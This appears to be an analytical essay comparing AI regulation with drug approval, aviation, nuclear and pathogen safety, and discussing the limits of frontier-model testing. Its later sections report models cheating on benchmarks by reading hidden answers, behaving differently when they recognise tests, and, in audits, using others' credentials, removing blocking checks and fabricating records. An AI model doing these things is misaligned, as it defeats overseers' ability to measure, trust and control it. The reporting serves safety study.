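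A British expert group recommended giving the first dose of a high-risk drug to one person and waiting to see how they react before dosing the next, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. European regulators also changed how companies choose the starting dose for these drugs. Companies had usually worked down from the highest dose that did not harm animals, but they now have to consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people.

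The test was dangerous, but the harm could not go beyond the six men who received the drug, which also made the mistake easy to learn from. If TGN1412 had been a contagious virus, it could have infected the hospital staff, and giving it to one volunteer at a time would have offered little protection.

### Frontier AI against Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that in approval regulation, the tests and the regulator's veto make each other stronger. The veto gives companies a reason to run more tests than they otherwise would, and the tests give the regulator grounds for its decision. Companies also want a good reputation with the agency because their future profits depend on drugs it has yet to approve. Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that this arrangement relies on.

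Regulators need an *identifiable product*, a condition that frontier AI only partly meets. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. AI developers keep adjusting their models, and other companies retrain them or connect them to new tools, either of which can change what the models can do. A regulator could register each version, but it would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new approval.

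Frontier AI does better on *identifiable firms*. Training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few well-known companies do it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this could change if training gets cheaper or if small organisations learn to improve existing models substantially. A model may also be deployed by a company that didn't build it and knows much less about it.

Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition of *measurable risks*. Toxicologists have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and know how to detect it, how often it happens and what it leads to. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI model might cause a catastrophe. AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators impose on banks. Both methods are biased towards scenarios that somebody has already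 imagined. For example, stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

*Observable testing* is a more practical problem. Drug trials take place in hospitals, where doctors and funding bodies can observe them, and the FDA knows about them in advance. An AI company can run a test on its own computers and keep no record of it. Legislators could require companies to register tests and admit inspectors, but the government would need to find the inspectors. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners.

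The last main condition is *observable development*. It's hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale because insurers won't pay for it. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, which authorities in the same country can probably find. They would have more trouble noticing that a company was using an unapproved model internally, and they have no authority over developers abroad. Foreign developers matter more for AI than for drugs, because a dangerous pill in one country doesn't usually hurt people in another.

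Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles to using this model for AI are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they don't consider these permanent. From 1906, the US government could remove dangerous drugs from the market, but it didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962, and the science of clinical trials developed in the meantime. They also recognize that some AI disasters might leave no opportunity to improve the rules afterwards.

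### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

*Certified Safe* proposes licensing frontier models in three stages. Before training, a company would need authorisation based on its security and the capabilities it expects the model to have. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the company would plan an experiment for each one. If the finished model passed, the company would receive a certificate specifying how it may deploy the model. The paper argues that there are few enough frontier models for a regulator to examine each one closely, and that AI development already has distinct stages at which the regulator could intervene.

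The five main challenges it lists include writing a complete set of requirements and devising reliable experiments to test them. A century of toxicology and clinical trials has supplied both for drugs. Without them, an agency would have the power to refuse models but no good basis for deciding which ones to refuse.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) focuses more on how the FDA got companies to produce information than on copying the agency. Before the FDA existed, drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked. The institute takes no position on whether a new agency is needed, but it also wants AI companies to prove that their products have benefits, since nobody can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits. It thinks FDA-style rules fit particular applications best, because the possible harms of a general-purpose model are too varied to list in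 advance. This makes sense for a program that reads X-rays, but the catastrophic risks come mainly from general-purpose models.

In October 2026, an opinion piece in the Observer suggested that AI companies should keep developing models as fast as they like and submit them to safety tests before release, much as pharmaceutical laboratories do with drugs. But thieves can steal an unreleased model and use it at once, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf rarely endangers anyone. *Certified Safe* proposes regulating training for this reason.

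Critics object most strongly to delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the FDA approved propranolol, an early beta blocker, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to such drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but not for the people who died waiting for a good one, whom it calls an "invisible graveyard". It adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model is often obsolete after 10 to 15 months. It also argues that large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones.

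Comparing the years drug development takes with the months AI development takes is misleading, because most of those years go into discovering the drug and waiting for patients to respond, which AI tests don't involve. But the FDA's review alone takes six to ten months, which would be much of a model's useful life. The objection that approval favors large companies is harder to answer. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, so the market concentration that critics fear may help make it feasible. A rule limited to the most expensive models would spare start-ups, though it might still discourage them from growing.

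The lives lost to delay are a strong argument for faster drug approval, since officials can compare them with the lives lost to bad approvals. But the delay in approving beta blockers doesn't show how strict a regulator should be with a technology that could cause an unrecoverable loss.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that the power to vet AI models would lead to capture by industry, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. But it thought the White House's informal reviews might be worse than an FDA-style agency, which would at least have to decide on technical grounds under a law that Congress wrote. This supports clear criteria and a right of appeal, whoever does the vetting.

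### Which parts to borrow

The incentive to produce evidence is the part of drug approval that transfers best to AI. AI companies, like drug companies, earn their money from a stream of new products, so a regulator whose approval they will need again has considerable influence over how they test. But the AI Now Institute observes that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on the market. A regulator should therefore require the important studies before approval.

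The burden of proof also transfers, provided the regulator can explain what would count as proof. A drug company has to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which are fairly well understood. A regulator could reasonably require an AI company to show that its model can't help a novice make a particular weapon, or that its security would stop a particular kind of thief. But no company could prove that its model is safe in general, so a regulator that demanded such proof would have to either ban every model or treat the requirement as a formality.

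An AI regulator would need the power to refuse at an earlier stage than the FDA does. The FDA decides whether a company may begin testing a drug on people, but it doesn't stop chemists from making the molecule. If an AI model could be stolen or could cause harm inside the company, a veto over its release would come too late, so the regulator would also need a say over training and internal use. Its decisions would apply only within its own country.

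Staged exposure suits models that a company runs on its own servers, but not published weights, which everyone gets on the same day. As the TGN1412 trial showed, the pauses between stages have to be longer than the harm takes to appear. That is hard to arrange when nobody knows how long it would take to prepare a dangerous use of the model. Staging also offers no protection against a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

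## What aviation, nuclear power and pathogen research require beyond tests

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and pathogen research use tests, but they add other requirements for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to test for. Nobody can measure how often an airliner's controls fail by waiting for crashes, and no virologist would release a virus to find out whether it starts a pandemic. Each field has also had a serious failure that these added requirements did not prevent.

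### Aviation: the worse the failure, the rarer it must be

An airliner manufacturer has to list what its systems do and work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. It then puts each failure in one of five classes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that engineers usually call AC 25.1309.

| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
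|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

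"Catastrophic" refers to much less harm in aviation than in the rest of the debate about tail risk, since no airliner crash threatens a society's survival.

The figure of 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

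For a popular aircraft type, the limit is looser than it looks. Suppose an airliner type has 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. One failure condition exactly at the limit would have a 36% chance of occurring at least once in that time, and 100 such conditions would cause about 45 accidents. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, gives another derivation of the limit that assumes only 100 aircraft of a type, but he notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that recent types have production runs in the thousands. The FAA replies that the limit isn't an accident-rate goal and that safety in service has been acceptable.

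Testing can't demonstrate such a low rate, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. They must also assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Two failures count as one unless manufacturers can show that they are independent. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but manufacturers can't use probabilities to claim it.

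Butler and Finelli (1991) show in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the reliability of redundant software depends heavily on whether its versions fail independently. In their example, a computer runs three separately written versions of a program once a second and uses the majority answer. Each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. The chance that the computer fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they don't. Hiring three teams doesn't guarantee independence, because different programmers can make the same mistake.

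#### Software

Engineers can't put a failure rate on a program the way they can on a pump, so the FAA looks at how carefully people developed the software. The industry standard, DO-178, sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it can't affect safety. The 1992 edition set 66 objectives for level A, 65 for B, 57 for C, 28 for D and none for E. The objectives include reviewing the requirements, tracing each requirement through to the code and its tests, and having people outside the development team check some of the work. The current edition, DO-178C, keeps this approach.

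Rushby points out a puzzle. The objectives are all about whether the program is correct, so why should meeting more of them make failures rarer? One answer is that a program may contain no dangerous faults at all, and more careful work makes this more likely:

P(failure) = P(faulty) × P(failure if faulty)

If careful work leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that a program has a dangerous fault, and a faulty program would fail once in a million hours, the chance of failure is 1 in a billion per hour. Both inputs are hard to establish for a real program, so the calculation shows why the method might work but doesn't prove that it does.

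In 2011, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He credited this partly to the standard and partly to thorough accident investigations, experienced companies and aircraft designs that change only every 10 or 20 years.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a new software function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

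Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and rated this failure in normal flight as major. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Because Boeing hadn't rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures didn't apply, and a design that depended on one sensor was acceptable.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 it happened again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. US accident investigators found that Boeing had tested unintended activations in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. A congressional inquiry found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.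 Boeing had also more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabiliser each time it activated.

The software did what Boeing had specified, so more careful programming would not have helped. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, observes that the standard relies on a separate safety process and on the system's requirements. Both were wrong in this case.

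The flight recorders revealed the fault, and satellite tracking showed that the second flight had moved like the first. Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, but they had missed earlier warnings. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same plane with the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely, but they did not explain in their written report how they had regained control. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

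Congress later instructed the FAA to put more weight on how quickly pilots respond to failures. Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers should verify that pilots will notice a warning and have time to act. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of pilot error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, manufacturers can assume in their analysis that pilots will respond successfully. The FAA can therefore still accept an overoptimistic assumption about pilots, though the manufacturer now has to defend it more explicitly.

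### Nuclear power: layers of protection

Reactor designers start with a list of *design-basis accidents*, which the plant must withstand without a serious release of radiation. In one, the largest cooling pipe breaks in two, and the designers have to show that the core would stay cool enough even if an important piece of emergency equipment failed at the same time.

Nuclear plants also use *defence in depth*, meaning several protective layers so that no single failure leads to disaster. Ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material, metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and in most designs a strong containment building surrounds the vessel. Operators try to prevent faults, automatic systems shut down and cool the reactor if prevention fails, and the authorities plan evacuations in case those systems fail too.

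#### Calculated and observed accidents

A list of design-basis accidents covers only what somebody thought to include. In 1975, a team led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen published a more systematic study, WASH-1400. The team used event trees and fault trees to trace how ordinary breakdowns and mistakes could combine to melt the core of either of two American reactors, a method called *probabilistic risk assessment*. WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that small leaks and human error contributed more to that risk than the large pipe break that had preoccupied regulators.

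A review group praised the method in 1978 but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though the containment held. The study had warned about accidents much like this one, and one had nearly happened in 1977, when a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake but noticed in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

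The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the rate in WASH-1400, one core melt would be expected in that time. Five reactors have melted down, in three major accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core per 4,000, both approximate.

This suggests, though not strongly, that the estimate was too low. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents by now. The study also covered two American reactors, whose designs were very different from Chernobyl's. Counting the five melted cores as independent events would lower the chance to about 0.4%, but they were not independent, since a single tsunami caused three of them.

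Designers of newer reactors often calculate a rate of one accident per 100,000 reactor-years or lower. By the rule of three, confirming this rate would take 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or about 700 years for the world's present reactors. These calculations are therefore more useful for finding a plant's weak points than for learning its true risk.

#### Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the emergency generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, leaving only one of the plant's thirteen generators working.

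If each of Fukushima Daiichi's thirteen generators had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of losing twelve would be around 1 in 10²³. That number is meaningless because one wave could flood the generators and their electrical equipment together, which is a typical common-cause failure. Extra generators in the same place would have lowered the calculated risk further without making the plant much safer. The generator that survived stood on higher ground and was cooled by air instead of seawater. It supplied the two nearest reactors, and neither melted down. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but also stood on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

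TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had prepared the plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, but the company asked for further study instead of building new defences. Under Japanese safety guidance, designers also did not need to plan for a long power cut, because the supply was expected to be restored soon. As with the 737 MAX, the analysis left out the dangerous case because of a convenient assumption.

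### Pathogen research: containment, review and refusal

US laboratories work at one of four *biosafety levels*. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than an open bench and a sink. Level 2 is for moderately dangerous microbes, and adds restricted access and protective cabinets. Level 3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious infections, and requires rooms where air flows in but can't drift back out. Level 4 is for deadly microbes that have no reliable treatment, and requires workers to wear pressurised suits or use sealed cabinets. The levels specify rooms, equipment and working habits, but don't set an acceptable rate of escapes comparable to aviation's 1 in a billion.

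A virus escape in England in 2007 showed how containment can fail outside the laboratory. Foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm a few miles from Pirbright, where a government institute and a vaccine company worked with the virus under strict containment. The virus's genes matched a 1960s strain that the laboratories used and that no longer circulated among animals, which identified the site as the source. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains, and that lorries from a building site had then carried contaminated mud past the farm. The organisations involved knew the drains needed work but hadn't agreed on who would pay for it. The authorities ended the outbreak by killing livestock, which isn't an option for a human disease.

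Because containment can fail, reviewers may examine an experiment before anyone does it. They can recommend against it or suggest a safer one, such as one using a virus that can't reproduce. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some kinds of genetic engineering, when nobody knew how dangerous they were. The following year they agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the suspected risk, and they relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

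But reviewers can't foresee every result. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus deadlier when they added a gene to it in the hope of making mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that were vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people.

#### US policy since 2014

From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. After the pause ended, the government had an expert panel review such proposals before funding them, but the panel saw only a handful. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days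 to replace the policy.

The new policy took more than a year to produce. Released in July 2026, it ends federal funding for certain gain-of-function research at home and abroad, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). It covers research on any biological agent, not just those on a list, if the research could seriously harm society and either aims at certain outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, or has a substantial risk of producing them. Research that only might fall into this category can still get funding after a review that includes an independent body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years.

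The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed the policy. He writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it prohibits experiments like those Fouchier and Kawaoka did on bird flu, and that a footnote extends it to the creation of mirror organisms. Purely computational work generally remains allowed.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the prohibited categories are too broad and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The society would rather invest in safer facilities and training. Its objection is reasonable for borderline cases, since a scientist who can't tell whether a project is legal may drop it. Much will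 depend on the agencies' guidance. As of early October 2026, the policy is due to take effect in mid-November. It doesn't yet apply to privately funded research in general, which could start a pandemic just as easily, although CIDRAP reports that officials will consider further rules for it.

### What carries over to a new technology

People in all three fields try to limit the possible loss, plan for the failure of a protective layer, review dangerous plans in advance and learn from near misses. Some of these practices require more knowledge of the hazard than others.

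Limiting the loss requires some idea of how the harm would spread, but not of how likely it is. A laboratory can keep a virus in a sealed room without knowing the odds of a leak. When Boeing repaired MCAS, it made the software compare both sensors and limited the software so that pilots could always overpower it. Developers of a poorly understood technology can similarly restrict what it can reach, although they may overlook a route by which harm could escape, as people did with Pirbright's drains.

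It is easy to ask what would happen if one protective layer failed, but much harder to show that the others would survive, because people usually discover shared causes of failure through accidents. Until a new field has that experience, it is safer to assume that protections of the same type, or in the same place, could all fail together. That assumption would have been sound at Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

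Advance review can also start early, as the biologists showed in 1974. It works best when scientists can name the dangerous result, as they can for mirror bacteria. It protects less against surprises like the mousepox virus, and a cautious review will sometimes stop harmless work.

People can learn from near misses before a science is mature, and doing so helps it mature. They need reliable records, and someone has to pass on what happened to those who could have the same accident. The crews at Davis-Besse and on the first Lion Air flight had already survived the failures that later caused disasters. The first escape of an organism that multiplies may itself cause a catastrophe, so near misses are most useful where a failure can happen without causing the full loss.

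The numerical limits and detailed standards are the hardest to transfer to AI. A target like 1 in a billion means little without data on how often parts fail and a reasonably complete list of what can go wrong. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) considers the figure only an analogy for AI, which lacks accident statistics, well-defined failures and stable behaviour. He would borrow the principle that a safety claim needs stronger evidence when the possible failure is worse or less reversible. In the talk *Scientific Certification*, Rushby said that standards like DO-178 work well in fields that change slowly but are less suitable for novel problems.

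An AI developer could easily adopt aviation's five severity classes, but it would be harder to decide which failures belong in each class. Boeing had built 737s for half a century when it assessed MCAS, yet it rated an MCAS failure two classes too low.

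## What tests of frontier AI can and cannot show

Unlike an airliner, a frontier AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so its developer mostly has to test the model as a whole. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that ties release and safeguards to risk thresholds. All three rely partly on test results to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS.

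### Four questions and the tests that address them

| Question | Typical test | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Exam questions about pathogens, or software tasks of increasing length | It can do at least this much | Someone with better tools might get more out of it |
| What does it tend to do? | Staged situations in which it could cheat or do harm, apparently unobserved | It misbehaves in some settings | It may have recognised the test |
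| Do its safeguards withstand attack? | Experts try to trick it into giving forbidden help or obeying hidden instructions | At least one attack works | Attackers may find another |
| Does it help people do harm? | People attempt a task with and without the model | It makes that task easier | Other people, or a newer model, might do better |

Tests of safeguards are good at showing which models are harder to compromise. Gray Swan, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI models, tried 15 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material a model reads. The chance of compromise was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. A gap that wide can help a customer choose a model, but an attacker who can keep trying can succeed even at the lower rate. At 2.3% per attempt, 100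 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The most direct test of whether a model helps people do harm is to give it to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

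Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut a novice's chances of success to about a quarter of what they would have been without AI, or raised them to about 2.6 times that level.

Hong and colleagues sized the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial with a 6.6% baseline success rate would need around 425 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

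More sensitive measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, although these results aren't independent, because the same people took part in every step. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

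The trial suggests that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into virologists, but it is less informative about catastrophe. It measured the average effect on paid volunteers, whereas a real attacker could be far more determined, and one success might be enough. On the other hand, the volunteers got a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, and developers have since replaced all the models involved.

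Evidence about newer models is weaker. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and described an exercise it had run with the model in the *system card*, the report that a developer publishes alongside a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. In one biological scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days unaided, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

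These are guesses about what people would have managed without AI, and the laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust them. Over the weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the next biological threshold. Thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it.

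### Lower bounds, and what can undermine them

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests set only a lower bound on a model's capability, because the result depends so much on how well the tester uses the model. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

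In principle, this problem can be solved for misuse, because testers only have to find everything that attackers could get a model to do. Testers may also have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safeguards, but they lose much of that advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights. An AI system acting on its own is harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that harmless early signs will always appear before a dangerous ability does, though many companies rely on this when they schedule tests.

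Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the case against upper bounds, but also shows that lower bounds are less secure than they sound. The models in the biology trial did very well on written virology tests, yet hardly helped novices finish the laboratory work. The high scores showed that the models could answer questions, but any conclusion about laboratories required a further assumption.

Models can also get a high score without having the skill being tested. Anthropic revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after better monitoring found more cases in which the model had solved web-research problems in unintended ways. The score fell only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%, but in other tests the result depends on how evaluators count cheating.

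Tests can sometimes set a rough upper limit on a model's ability at a particular, well-understood task. If testers train a model specifically for the task, give it good tools and still see it fail by a wide margin, it probably can't do the task. They should expect that limit to hold only until someone improves the tools. Barnett and Thiergart grant that such training might work where people can supply examples, but they object that nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

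### One model, three measurements

METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models. TIME reported that Beth Barnes, METR's founder, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop such tests. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

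In June 2026, METR (2026) published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it got hold of hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
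| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR's range for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was less than five times the lower end. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end is eight times the lower end under the usual rule, and nearly 900 times if METR leaves out the cheating.

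It is reasonable to count cheating as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what is plausible, and METR's own test did little to support it.

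METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would be more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehavior.

Some newer models cheat much less in tests. Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rate alone doesn't show whether OpenAI has largely fixed the problem or the model has become better at recognising tests.

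### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. Each model judged 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random test and one random real session, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

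Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores don't show how often a model suspects a test unprompted or acts on that suspicion. The scores also depend on the models having answered honestly.

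Reading a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable way to tell whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a pattern of internal activity that separates tests from ordinary conversations in all six open-weight models it examined, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers would mention one. This suggests that models can register a test without writing it down, though the pattern may partly reflect other differences between test questions and ordinary chats, such as subject matter.

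The most important question for safety is whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and in which direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of this that OpenAI researchers published on 3 November 2026. The researchers compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

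The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only roughly, but the result is still good evidence that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

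A small experiment a week later found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation where it could cheat, sometimes adding a line that called the situation a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered one scenario, and the post describes it as very tentative. But a model that behaves better when told it is being tested would look safer in a safety test than it is in use.

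Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's own investigators examined records of the model's behavioural tests with tools that show some of its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the records, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating whether this awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much. This gap is serious because the two November experiments gave opposite results.

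#### What developers do about it

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that the model knew it was being tested, then repeated some of its tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also tells its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. If they did, recognising a test would not affect the results.

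OpenAI still uses fixed tests to compare models, but it also monitors their behavior during training and real use. It also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records. OpenAI expects models to keep getting better at detecting tests, so newer models may recognize a test that earlier ones did not.

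### The dilemma of testing a capable agent

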